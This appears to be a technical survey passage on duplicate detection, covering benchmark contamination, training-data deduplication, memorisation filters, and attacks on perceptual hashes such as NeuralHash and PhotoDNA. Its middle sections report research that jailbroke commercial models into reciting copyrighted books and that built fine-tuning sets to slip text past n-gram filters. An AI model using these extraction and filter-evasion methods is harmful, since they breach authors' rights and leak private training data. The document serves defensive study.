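Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates to test whether they affect benchmark scores. They used MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries, because they could generate new stories from the same underlying clues. After training on rewritten versions of half the mysteries, Olmo 3's score rose from 66 to about 86 per cent on both halves. Training on the texts with the most similar embeddings, none of which were duplicates, made hardly any difference, so similarity of subject alone does not explain the gain.

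A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. For each of 125 mysteries, they mixed rewritten versions into ordinary training data at that rate. They then tested three models on 125 other mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data. The table shows the models' accuracy on these.

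| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the scores by 10 to 11 points, at least about as much as exact copies did. Exact copies had their largest effect on the copied mysteries, on which both Qwen models scored at least 99 per cent. Removing only exact copies would therefore prevent the most obvious memorisation but could leave much of the general score inflation.

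The dose is probably unrealistic for mysteries. It comes from MBPP, whose exercises resemble thousands of beginners' programming lessons, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The result for Olmo 3 is also weaker than it appears in the table, because the model trained on clean data got worse in the later rounds of training, which widened the gap.

Results for the other benchmarks were mixed. Training on reworded logic puzzles barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. Training on duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems by 7 points, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55 to 67 per cent, so at least some of what the model learned was useful beyond MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it stays within one benchmark, and they found this most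 clearly for MuSR. Even that evidence is limited, because Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the comparison test and so had shown no ability there that training could visibly improve.

### Canary strings

Some benchmark authors try to avoid similarity matching by putting a canary string, a long random code, in their files. Developers can search for the exact code and delete any document containing it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, made the practice common, and other benchmarks have adopted or extended its code. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the developers of Google's PaLM model filtered their data for the code.

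A canary string almost never occurs by chance, and it can mark documents that don't resemble any test question, such as a discussion of a benchmark or a transcript of a model attempting it. But it works only if everyone who copies the material also copies the string, and if developers search for it. Several models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the BIG-bench string, so documents containing it were evidently in their training data. Google chose not to filter by canary strings and searches for the text of benchmark questions instead.

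A model's ability to repeat a benchmark's canary string does not prove that it has seen the test. People have also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation, and a model could have learned it there. Exact matching on the string can also remove documents that contain no test questions, such as these posts, because the string shows only that someone wanted developers to leave the document out.

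### What a wider match would delete

Even checks for exact text sometimes produce false positives. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the items flagged as contaminated and found that 1 to 3 per cent were false positives, depending on the collection. These involved very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which is in a test of common sense but also appeared on a web page among unrelated lines of dialogue.

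Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, compared exact matching with a somewhat wider search that tolerates replaced, added and missing words. Among 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338, and the wider search added 36. The researchers inspected all 36 by hand and judged that 18 were reworded copies, often differing only in a comma, and 11 were the same question with different numbers. The other seven, or 19 per cent, were false positives.

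This drawback is small, but so was the benefit. The search compares texts word by word, so Yoneda and colleagues note that it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would miss most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data, which have different wording throughout.

Embeddings catch more duplicates, but no similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from other texts. In the Olmo 3 study, duplicates made up 60 to 85 per cent of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Deleting every match above 0.8 would therefore remove many texts that are not duplicates and still miss the duplicates below it. The best threshold also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues found that abstract algebra questions are so alike that a threshold of 0.4 would produce many false positives, while 0.8 would miss reworded sociology questions.

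Spiesberger and colleagues suggest replacing the threshold with a small model trained to recognise duplicates. Judged by the larger models' labels, their version for MBPP found 89 per cent of the duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other pairs. However, a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. If only 4 in 10,000 texts are duplicates of a given item, the same error rates would produce about 20 false matches for every true one. The rate of false matches on random text should be lower, because the test probably contained closer pairs than a random sample would. Even so, a developer would do better to run such a model only on texts that an embedding search has already selected.

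Even with a perfect detector, developers would have to decide how much to delete. At a rate of 4 in 10,000 training examples for each test item, duplicates of MBPP's 257 test items would make up about 10 per cent of the training examples if no example duplicated more than one item. The real share must be lower, since many exercises overlap, but the deletions would remove many basic programming lessons. For example, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum is a standard exercise, and a model that never saw it would be tested more fairly but would be a worse programmer.

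Contamination is even harder to define for tests of knowledge. One MMLU question is which meat goes into a traditional Reuben sandwich. Yang and colleagues found a training example with the same question after a short description of the sandwich, and count it as contamination. The model could learn the same fact from an encyclopaedia article that had the description but not the question. A matcher broad enough to remove the article too would leave the model no fair way to learn the answer.

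A rule that deletes a whole document because of one shared passage also discards the rest of the text, even when the match is correct. Xu and colleagues found benchmark questions quoted as examples in papers and blog posts, which such a rule would delete entirely. A developer can keep most of this text by removing only the shared passage.

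## Near-duplicate checks on training data and model output

Developers also search their training data for duplicates unrelated to benchmarks. A language model is more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in its training data and may later reproduce it, which matters if the text is private or under copyright. Developers can reduce this risk by removing repeated text before training, which is called deduplication, and by using an output filter like Copilot's after training.

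Both checks use the training data as the reference list. Most of that data is unobjectionable, so a match shows only that the text is not new.

### Removing copies before training

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* is the best-known evidence for deduplication. It found that removing exact repeats cut verbatim reproduction of training text about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), which describes a deduplication tool. *FOLD* (2026) reports that fuzzy deduplication, which also removes near-identical text, makes training cheaper as well.

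How much developers remove depends heavily on how they define a duplicate. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares two definitions on 13,197 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Exact comparison marked 5.8 per cent of them as duplicates, while MinHash with a threshold of 0.9 marked 31.3 per cent.

### Verbatim and approximate memorisation

Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* defines verbatim memorization as generating long passages that exactly match a model's training data. It gives the example of The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, which included an exhibit of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles from their opening sentences. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage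 of training text and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A model would almost never reproduce 50 tokens (about 38 words) by chance.

Approximate memorisation also covers output that is close to the training text but not identical, so measuring it requires a distance measure and a threshold. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) scored similarity from 0 to 1, based mainly on shared n-grams, and counted anything above 0.75 as memorised. By this definition, models had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact comparison suggested. The researchers chose 0.75 by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many passages or too few.

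### A filter that blocks every exact repetition

Ippolito and colleagues then built an output filter that blocks exact repetition of any passage on its list. The filter stores runs of ten tokens in a Bloom filter, a compact table that relies on several hash functions. The table sometimes reports a run that is not on the list, but it never misses one that is. Before the model adds a token to its answer, the filter checks whether that token would complete a listed run. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

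The researchers tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on about 800 gigabytes of public data. They listed only the runs that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. The table took 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for a table of every run.

The filter made the output much less similar to the training text, but some passages remained close copies. A rule against ten matching tokens in a row can allow a 50-token passage with only five tokens changed. The models produced altered copies without being asked to. When the filter blocked a model's first choice of token, the model sometimes chose a trivial variant and then continued the memorised passage.

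The hash functions worked correctly here. The filter failed because it matched only unbroken runs of ten identical tokens, whereas a reader would recognise the passage despite a few differences.

GitHub's filter for Copilot had a similar weakness. Ippolito and colleagues, who had only an ordinary user's access, got Copilot to produce slightly altered copies of well-known public code with the filter switched on. Some of their prompts steered Copilot towards a different style, but others just quoted common passages. They tested an early version of Copilot, and GitHub has not published how the filter works.

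A looser definition would catch more of these copies, but Ippolito and colleagues warn that a filter using their own approximate measure could block a lot of output that people would not consider copied. They also see no way to anticipate every style a capable model might use to restate a passage.

### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 to see how much of 13 published books each would reproduce. They had black-box access and supplied only a short passage from the start of each book. Two models continued the text on request, and the other two did so only after a jailbreak. The table shows the best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

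| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. The book is also an extreme case, since most tests on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent of the text or less.

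The researchers joined matching passages separated by small gaps and counted the result only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the right order. They could not use exact equality as their measure. A model that gets each word of a memorised book right 99.9 per cent of the time will reproduce a given 38-word passage perfectly with probability 0.999³⁸, about 96 per cent, but a 5,000-word chapter with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, less than 1 per cent. An exact comparison of chapters would therefore miss nearly all the copying.

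This definition is cautious. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models were trained, and none of the four could continue it. The definition also excludes imitation. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* used the book's characters and plot but scored zero because it contained no long near-verbatim passage. Even a low score can represent a lot of text. The 4 per cent for GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words.

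Gemini had a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material that sometimes made it return an empty response. Researchers still recovered three quarters of the Harry Potter book from Gemini.

In a second study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found higher percentages using a much looser definition of reproduction. They had the access of a customer who can fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of books that were not among the examples. The prompts were plot summaries with no text from the books.

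Here a word counted as reproduced if it belonged to a matching run of at least five words in any of 100 attempts. In the main test, the models reproduced an average of 48.5 per cent of a book. But about three quarters of the reproduced words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in runs of 50 or more. These longest runs therefore made up roughly 3 per cent of the average book.

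The short matches are not all coincidence, since GPT-4o covered only 7.4 per cent by the same measure before fine-tuning. For a few books, long passages alone make up a substantial share of the text. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, so the choice of definition hardly matters for that book.

### Removing the matches and training again

Liu and colleagues, who compared definitions of n-gram overlap, tested deduplication more directly. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half each model could complete exactly from the first. They found about 150,000 such passages for a model of 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted every match for these passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

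When the researchers deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed up to about 40 per cent of the passages verbatim. They searched the original data for a random sample of these passages and found near-copies of every one. The near-copies differed enough to escape the filter, but a model could still learn the passages from them.

Under the strictest filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Many of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having memorised them. But this filter also deletes a lot of unrelated text. If a listed passage contains "at the end of the", the filter deletes every 50-token stretch that contains the same phrase.

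The 40 per cent therefore shows that whether text counts as "not in the training data" depends on the definition used, not that models can reproduce text they have never seen in any form. A developer who removed a private document by exact matching could honestly report that it was gone, even though the model might still complete it.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the fine-tuning data can exploit the definition. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, then taught models to complete them using examples that shared no n-gram of the prohibited length with the texts. Together, the examples contained enough of a text for the model to reconstruct it, even though no single example contained enough to match it. Not every attempt succeeded, but larger models generally did better.

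The researchers conclude that a better measure of similarity between two documents would not fully solve the problem, because a matcher that compares documents one at a time can't detect what many documents reveal together. Whoever made the examples already had the text, and the way they constructed the set put information about it into the training data. However, this kind of manipulation requires control over the training data, and the naturally occurring cases in the first experiment were mostly harmless.

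### Altered copies add up

Near-copies can have a joint effect even when nobody designs them to. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured this with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given text was in its training data. The attack's AUC is the probability that it rates a random text from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

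The researchers added 100 artificial passages of about 100 tokens each to a collection of books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the collection. Each passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced.

| Copies in the training data | AUC for the original passage |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
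| Ten copies, nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

If altered copies had no effect on the memory of the original, the values in the second and third rows would be 0.59. Copies with four replacements affected it nearly as much as exact copies did.

Authors can hide such passages in their work as "copyright traps" to find out later whether a company trained a model on it. Deduplication removes traps that repeat exactly, so the party trying to evade the matcher in this study is, unusually, an author protecting a book.

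*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), a larger study by the same researchers, measured the effect of one altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, the fraction was 0.60 to 0.65 in the four models tested, so two altered copies had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. The figure of 0.8 that *Merlin* gives for near-copies in general is the upper end of what the researchers found.

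Rewording had much less effect than replacing a few tokens. Paraphrases by three language models counted for 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that shared more four-token runs with the original counted for more. Passages with 15 random token replacements counted for 0.43, although the replacements badly distorted the meaning. In the Imperial College London article *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) reports that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, but the study's results do not support this for paraphrases.

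For memorisation, then, a matcher that counts shared tokens seems to measure roughly the right thing, and an embedding would be a poor substitute. The opposite held for benchmarks, where training on semantic duplicates raised scores about as much as exact copies did. A developer who wants to prevent both problems needs two definitions of a duplicate. (Shilov and colleagues tested fairly small models and note that larger ones might remember meaning better.)

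Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which eliminated half of the original data. The researchers selected 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each. They estimated that each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits, and more than 20,000 within 50. If each of the 4,000 counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, they have the combined effect of at least 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 real ones.

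The check missed these passages mainly because it compared whole documents, and two documents can share a paragraph and still have a low similarity score. A common alternative is to delete any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, but the researchers estimate that this would still leave about 2,500 copies of each passage that differ from it by at most 20 edits.

Deleting all near-copies would remove some useful text. One group consists of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow a template and differ only in the name and a few facts. A program that looks for repeated wording treats these articles as duplicates, even though a reader who wants to know about a particular commune needs the article on that commune.

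### What a matcher's decisions reveal

Debenedetti and colleagues describe a harm that arises when the matcher works as intended, unlike the earlier harms, which came from missed matches. Deduplication can remove a document because a similar one is present, so someone who can tell that their own document was removed learns something about what other people contributed.

The researchers tested this with small image classifiers and an attacker who could add pictures to the training data and query the finished model. The attacker tried to tell whether a particular picture was in the collection. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the best attack identified 6 per cent of the pictures in the collection without deduplication, and 98 per cent when the system deleted all copies of any duplicated picture.

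In a system that keeps one copy of each picture, the leak was 41 per cent with exact matching and 90 per cent with approximate matching, which tolerates small changes. Approximate matching leaked more because similarity is not transitive, so several pictures can depend on the same target without matching each other.

Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can influence a trained model. Let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one example, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

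$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and *δ* is a small allowance, here 0.00001. With *ε* = 1, one example can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. Debenedetti and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a dataset, trained models with differential privacy and measured how much the whole system leaked.

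| Stated budget | Largest factor it allows | Measured budget, at least | Corresponding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 17 | 24 million |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 3.6 billion |

The privacy proof was sound, but it applied to the dataset after deduplication. It covers two datasets that differ in only one picture, and collections that differed in one picture before deduplication could differ in hundreds afterwards.

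Output filters leak information about training data in a simpler way. If a filter blocks all training text, any text it lets through was not in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to date Copilot's training data. They examined successive changes to a popular open-source project and found that, with the filter on, Copilot could produce the code from every change after October 2021. They concluded that GitHub had last collected data in that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models.

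That code was public, so the result harmed nobody. In a simulation with private data, the researchers put 1,000 secret cryptographic keys on the list of a filter meant to protect GPT-Neo's training data. The model had not been trained on the keys, so they could leak only through the filter. An attacker with black-box access who knew the standard opening line of a key file recovered about 90 per cent of them, using several hundred thousand queries per key on average.

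Differential privacy can't prevent this, because it limits what the model learns, while the filter checks text against the data directly. When a tolerant filter blocks a passage, the attacker learns only that something similar is on the list, but when it lets one through, the attacker learns that nothing similar is.

The same problem affects filters that keep a record of users' requests. One defence against attacks on image classifiers stores a fuzzy hash of every submitted picture and rejects later pictures that are too similar. Debenedetti and colleagues sent such a system 2,000 pictures, half of which other users had already submitted. They used the rejections to identify that half without error.

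Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication. Repeated text is so much easier to extract that leaving it in would usually do more harm than removing it, and differential privacy works poorly on data with many duplicates. A correct privacy guarantee would have to cover the matching step as well as the training.

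## Secrecy, second checks and human review

If a matcher can't withstand attack on its own, its operator can keep the matcher and the reference list secret, act only after several matches, or have a second matcher or a person check each result. Most public evidence about these safeguards concerns image hashes, where a false match can lead to a police report. Researchers have also tried to make the hashes themselves harder to attack.

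### Keeping the matcher secret

Outsiders uncovered PhotoDNA's unpublished algorithm in stages. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, by Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, a likely description was public by 2014, seven years before the working program leaked.

NeuralHash lost its secrecy much faster. Apple announced its scanning plan in August 2021. By the 18th of that month, someone had noticed the hash in iPhone software Apple had already released, and people had worked out how it operated and found two images with the same code (Schneier, 2021, *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*).

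Apple could hardly have prevented this, because its plan ran the hash on users' devices. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, Apple (2021) also relied on outside researchers to inspect the code and confirm that it compared photographs only with the list of abuse images. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that such checks depend on reverse engineering, which also gives an attacker the hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel likewise conclude that the design of a matcher on users' devices can't stay secret. They describe building a perceptual hash that resists white-box attacks as a much harder open problem than building one that resists black-box attacks.

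Secrecy is more useful when the matcher runs only on a company's server. In tests by Sun and colleagues, white-box evasion succeeded almost five times as often as black-box evasion. A server can also limit how many pictures an account submits. But a leaked hash is hard to replace, because someone has to compute new codes from the original pictures. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold those pictures.

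The reference list is a separate secret. Apple planned to encrypt it so that a phone could not determine whether a photograph matched. Educated Guesswork notes that the list might still leak, and that someone who knows a particular picture is on it can compute that picture's code without seeing the list.

### What a hash reveals about its picture

A leaked list would do less harm if the codes revealed nothing about the pictures. Another 2008 requirement for PhotoDNA was that it must not "extract or share any identifiable image content". PhotoDNA's designer later claimed nobody could reverse the hash. Deryck and colleagues disproved this by recovering the rough shapes in a picture from its code.

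Hawkes and colleagues had already recovered approximate faces from four kinds of hash, including PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. They assumed that the attacker has the code and can run the hash. Using a graphics card from 2015, they trained a neural network on 1,000 celebrity portraits and tested it on others. The reconstructed portraits showed hair colour, hair length, the shape of the face and some of the background. They thought the PhotoDNA results were arguably the best.

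They also measured the share of hash bits that the reconstructed and original portraits had in common. Averaged over three hashes, it was 74 per cent for portraits recovered from PhotoDNA codes, 66 per cent for NeuralHash and 60 per cent for PDQ. They treat even 50 per cent as recovering half of a picture's features, which is too generous because two unrelated pictures would agree on about half the bits of an ideal hash. The sample portraits are better evidence than these scores, but a stranger could not necessarily identify someone from a resemblance in hair and face shape.

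*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* cites studies in which researchers identified the kind of object in a picture from its NeuralHash code, and one in which they failed to do this with PhotoDNA. Given the later reconstructions, that failure probably had more to do with the method than with any lack of information in the code.

The leak matters particularly for Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who were under 18 when intimate pictures of them were taken. Users send a PDQ hash of the picture, and online platforms use it to look for copies. The service received about 89,000 hashes in 2023. It assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash, but Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice that year to say this was wrong. They received no reply.

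They suggest that people might report only pictures that are already online or likely to appear there soon. This would put fewer hashes at risk, but it would also discourage some people from using the service before a picture spreads, when it could help them most. A better remedy would be private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let a platform learn only which reported hashes match its own pictures. Ordinary versions are too slow for platforms with billions of pictures, and the researchers had not yet designed a suitable one.

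Longer hashes can reduce accidental collisions, but they also tend to reveal more about the picture. A hash of *n* bits can contain at most *n* bits of information about its picture. Each additional effective bit halves the rate of accidental collisions by recording more information that distinguishes the picture from others, and an attacker can use that information too.

A PhotoDNA code is 1,152 bits long, but its effective length for portraits is only about 34 bits because the matching threshold ignores small differences between codes. The code's length therefore adds little protection, and anyone who obtains the full code has what amounts to a coarse sketch of the picture.

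### Waiting for thirty matches

Apple expected to require about 30 matches before acting on an account. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion, and it assumed a false match rate of one in a million. That was about 33 times the rate in its test, in which NeuralHash produced three false matches when 100 million photographs were compared with hashes from NCMEC's collection.

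Apple planned to enforce this limit with secret sharing. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares, any ten of which are enough to reconstruct it, while nine reveal nothing. Similarly, Apple's servers could not have read any of an account's matches until there were enough of them.

At Apple's assumed error rate, someone with a million photographs should expect one false match. If the errors are independent, the number of false matches *X* follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and

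$$\Pr(X \ge 30)=\sum_{k=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}\approx 1.4\times 10^{-33}$$

By the same calculation, an account could hold nearly six million photographs before the risk reached one in a trillion.

Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* objects that Apple's test sample was small compared with the billions of photographs people upload, and that Apple had not said what the test photographs showed or how long the list was. The sample size is not a serious problem, because three errors in 100 million suggest a true rate below about one in 11 million for photographs like those in the test, well below the rate Apple assumed. The kind of photograph matters more. At the collision rate that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for portraits, comparing a million portraits with 80,000 listed portraits would produce about 46 false matches, enough to flag the account.

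But few people have a million portraits. With 100,000, the expected number of false matches would be about five, and if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be far below one in a trillion. Requiring several matches therefore protects very well against independent errors.

But errors are not independent when photographs resemble each other. If someone holds down the shutter button and takes 30 nearly identical pictures, a tolerant matcher may give them all the same code. Then if one falsely matches a listed image, all 30 do. At Apple's assumed error rate, a single burst has about a one in a million chance of this, which is a million times Apple's limit for the whole account. Removing exact duplicates would not help, because the pictures in a burst differ slightly.

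This example assumes that the matcher treats every image in the burst alike. NeuralHash often doesn't, since it gave different codes to about two thirds of the portraits that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel thought should match. A more tolerant hash would miss fewer copies, but its errors within a burst would be more likely to occur together.

Educated Guesswork points out that the calculation also does not apply to pictures crafted to match. Each additional match that Apple requires makes an accidental false alarm many times less likely. But an attacker who can craft one false match can repeat the work for the others, so requiring 30 matches makes the attack only about 30 times as much work. The attacker must also get all the pictures into the victim's account.

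Even if the matcher made no mistakes, the requirement would have prevented Apple from detecting someone with only a few listed images. Open Privacy was willing to assume that Apple wanted to catch only prolific offenders.

### A second matcher

After an account passed the limit, Apple's servers would have checked low-resolution copies of the matching pictures with a second perceptual hash. Apple chose this step to reject pictures that someone had crafted to fool NeuralHash.

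The benefit depends on how often the second hash accepts a picture that has already fooled the first:

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong})=\Pr(\text{first wrong})\times\Pr(\text{second wrong}\mid\text{first wrong})$$

If the first hash wrongly matches one picture in a million and the second also matches one in a thousand of those, both are wrong about one picture in a billion. The second hash's error rate on ordinary photographs could be much lower than one in a thousand, but the result depends only on its error rate on the pictures the first hash got wrong. That rate may be higher because both hashes can confuse the same pictures, such as portraits that really do look alike.

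A picture crafted to fool one hash will not necessarily fool another, but an attacker who has both hashes can try to fool both at once. Educated Guesswork therefore argues that the second hash must be secret as well as independent. Secrecy is more realistic for a hash on Apple's servers than for NeuralHash, and Apple could replace the server hash without changing the software on users' phones. Secrecy may not be enough if the two matchers are too similar. In the attacks on semantic caches, prompts crafted with one embedding model often worked against another.

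Requiring two matchers to agree also increases the number of missed copies. If each misses 5 per cent of altered copies, together they miss between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlap. An offender has to get past only one of them. The prompt filter GuardrailAgent instead blocks a prompt if any of its checks flags it, which makes evasion harder but adds false alarms. An operator has to decide whether misses or false alarms matter more.

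Apple also planned to protect the list itself by using only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied, so that one organisation could not add a political picture on its own. Educated Guesswork objects that two governments could cooperate to put each other's pictures on the list.

### Human review

Human review is the best protection against crafted pictures meant to incriminate someone. Such a picture has to look innocent to its recipient, so a reviewer will usually see that it is not abuse material. Apple's reviewers would have judged only whether the pictures showed abuse, not whether they matched something on the list, so a political picture on the list would have led to a report only if Apple had also told its reviewers to report it.

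Human review does not help with evasion, because nobody looks at pictures that fail to match. It also does not protect someone if a hijacker uses their account to post real abuse material.

Human review is manageable at some scales even when the matcher performs badly. If a reviewer had spent ten seconds on each of the 1,098,047 items that Amazon removed from its training data in 2025, the review would have taken about 3,050 hours, or less than two years for one full-time employee. It would have prevented more than a million false reports. Review would be harder for a service that receives crafted pictures in bulk, because an attacker can produce them automatically, but a second matcher could reject many before they reached a person.

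Human review also exposes private pictures to strangers. Apple's design limited this by showing reviewers only low-resolution copies of matching pictures, and only after both automated checks had flagged the account. Automated checks that remove false matches therefore also protect privacy.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe further problems at companies that already use hash matching. The company has to store wrongly flagged pictures while it reviews them, which may take a long time. Meanwhile it may suspend the user's account, cutting them off from personal data and damaging their reputation. The paper cites documented cases of severe consequences for people wrongly flagged, but gives no details. Restoring the account afterwards doesn't undo all of this harm, so it matters whether a company reviews a match before or after acting on it.

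A prompt filter has to respond almost immediately, so a person can't review each refusal first.

### Strengthening the hash itself

DualShield, the defence Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, combines a majority vote over noisy comparisons with small changes to reference pictures before publication. Operators can add it to an existing neural hash without retraining the hash.

Across eight hashes, DualShield reduced the average success rate of white-box evasion from 98.6 to 11.8 per cent, and of black-box evasion from 20.6 to 1.3 per cent. The tests set three limits on how much the attacker could change a picture. Fewer than one in a thousand white-box attempts succeeded at the smallest limit, compared with 31 per cent at the largest, though the pictures were then much more visibly distorted.

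The mathematical guarantee covers much smaller changes. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and at least a share *p* of all possible noisy comparisons would give a match, then no change to the uploaded picture with a Euclidean size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can turn the match into a non-match. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Sun and colleagues set *σ* to 0.1 and made 5,000 comparisons per pair. If all 5,000 give a match, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.001^(1/5000), or 0.9986. This corresponds to 2.99 standard deviations, so *R* is 0.299.

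Seven of the eight hashes averaged this maximum, so the number of comparisons limited the guarantee. Ten times as many comparisons would raise *R* only to about 0.36. The smallest attacks in the tests made changes more than 130 times as large as the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The defence's success against them is an experimental result that a better attack might overturn.

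The published guarantee covers only evasion. The same theorem implies that a clear non-match stays a non-match within the certified distance, but this would give little protection against an attacker who can make larger changes.

DualShield also makes some hashes less tolerant of harmless changes. One of them, SSCD, missed 0.5 per cent of mildly altered copies without the defence and 23.6 per cent with it, mainly after cropping or rotation. For NeuralHash, the figure rose from zero to 7.7 per cent.

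Nobody can strengthen abuse images before publication, because offenders already have the originals. Without that step, white-box evasion still succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time and black-box evasion 18 per cent. The vote also requires noisy versions of the reference picture, which a company that holds only hashes can't make. A child-safety organisation could supply hashes of many noisy copies, but those hashes might reveal more about the picture.

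Yang and colleagues certified CertPHash, the first hash of its kind, against both evasion and collisions, but the two guarantees cover different kinds of image. The 100 per cent guarantee against evasion is for photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. The 95 per cent guarantee against collisions is for handwritten digits, because the method of proof could not handle the larger network needed for photographs.

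When the researchers tried to craft collisions using changes larger than the evasion guarantee covers, they succeeded for 19 per cent of photographs and 21 per cent of digits. Against an undefended network, they succeeded for 90 per cent of photographs and 100 per cent of digits. Ordinary training against attacks, which gives no guarantee, reduced the success rate to 22 per cent for photographs but only to 57 per cent for digits.

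These experiments also show how training a hash to tolerate alterations can produce false matches. When Yang and colleagues left out the part of the training that separates different pictures, ordinary false matches became much more common. Training the hash to tolerate up to five random alterations at once also raised the false-match rate, to between 4 and 10 per cent, compared with about zero for up to two alterations. The researchers suggest that giving more weight to separating different pictures might correct this.

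Training against attacks does not always work. *DINOHash* presents a hash trained this way as resistant to attack, but white-box evasion succeeded against it every time in tests by Sun and colleagues.

| Hash or defence | Guarantee against evasion | Guarantee against collisions | Unrelated pairs that matched in the tests by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertPHash, PhotoDNA version | Changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel | None | About 6% |
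| CertPHash, PDQ version | The same changes, for 99.9% of digits | 95% of digits, compared only with other test digits | 100% |
| DINOHash | None | None | 0% |
| DualShield | Changes of up to about 0.3 in total | None reported | At most 0.3% for the six hashes other than CertPHash |

Yang and colleagues tested their PDQ version on digits, whereas Sun and colleagues used photographs. If both groups used the same trained network, this difference may help explain why Yang's version matched every unrelated pair.
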